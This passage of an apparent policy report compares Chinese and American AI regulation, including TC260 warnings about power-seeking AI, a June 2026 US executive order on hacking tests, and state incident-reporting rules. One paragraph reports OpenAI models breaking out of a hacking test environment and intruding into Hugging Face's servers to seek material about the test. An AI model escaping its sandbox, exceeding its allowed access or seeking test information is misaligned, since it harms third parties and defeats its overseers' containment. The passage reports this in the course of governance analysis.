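| Passages on models that escape tests, in version 3.0 of the framework | September 2026 | Borrowing and reaction to incidents |
| WAICO | Proposed in July 2025, founded in July 2026 | Diplomacy |

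The two measures with the most legal force, filing and labeling, have the weakest connection to the transition plans. They come from a system for regulating online content that predates the plans. The measures closest to the plans came later, mostly through scientists and companies, and are voluntary.

AI Frontiers notes that the alliance's commitments closely mirror those from Seoul. Some of the vocabulary now appears in the Party press. In a July commentary for *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan explains loss of control with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the Earth into paper clips. Zhong also cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of a complete loss of control at 10–20%.

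The origin of TC260's first warning about AI that seizes power is harder to determine. The warning came out in September 2024, ten months after the Bletchley summit, so TC260 could have taken it from there. But China's UN ambassador had already raised the general worry about human control when he asked for a stop button in July 2023, before the summit. The more specific list of self-copying and power-seeking behavior probably came from international research.

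Zhong was reacting to that month's intrusion at Hugging Face, which shows most clearly how both countries respond to the same incident. OpenAI had relaxed its models' restrictions to measure their hacking ability but had not given them direct internet access. The models broke out of the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and got into its servers. TC260's September framework describes this kind of incident.

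The intrusion can't explain Xi's warning, because Xi raised loss of control in January and OpenAI didn't reveal its models' role until the second half of July. The intrusion also didn't lead Chinese commentators to American conclusions. Zhong blamed it on a market-driven American approach that pays too little attention to safety, and criticized the EU for regulating too strictly. Zhong proposed strengthening governance while continuing to develop AI, whereas Amodei was calling for slower progress two months later.

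Incidents that affect both countries are still the most promising source of future convergence. They give regulators a specific failure to prevent, and neither country has to accept the other's theory of AI to respond. The Chinese guidelines that followed OpenClaw cover practical matters that engineers in both countries could probably agree on.

### The American comparison

The plans are mostly Western, but they are not US government policy. President Biden's October 2023 order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and share safety test results, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

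In June 2026 Trump signed a narrower order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary process for developers. An American laboratory building a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, for example, may ask whether it is a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. The laboratory may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. If the laboratory never asks, the order doesn't compel it to do anything. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release.

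BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access and that some industry officials wanted only 14. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* describes the final order as a modest shift towards oversight. That description is fair compared with Trump's earlier policy, but the order requires less of developers than Biden's did and far less than the transition plans would.

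| | Chinese filing | US order of June 2026 | ControlAI's training licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Public service that could influence opinion | Advanced hacking ability | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute |
| Timing | Before public launch | Before release to trusted partners | Before training |
| Main concern | Content, rights and consumer harm | Cyberattacks | Superintelligence and loss of control |
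| Compulsory | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who decides | The CAC, which is also a Party office | Director of the NSA decides which models are covered | Independent regulator |

China's rules are compulsory, as ControlAI wants, but they apply to the wrong systems. The American order is aimed at a dangerous ability, but company participation is voluntary. Neither country has an independent regulator in charge, so the complaint about political control applies to both.

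American states have gone further than the federal government. GCSP's article cites California's duty to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, and New York's reporting deadline of about 72 hours. Both rules are binding on frontier developers, and China has no close equivalent.

The two national systems could move closer without a treaty if Washington made its hacking tests compulsory or the CAC added similar tests to the filing process. The American step looks unlikely for now, since Trump warned at the Shenzhen meeting in November that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The Chinese step would be legally easier because it would need only a revised filing standard.
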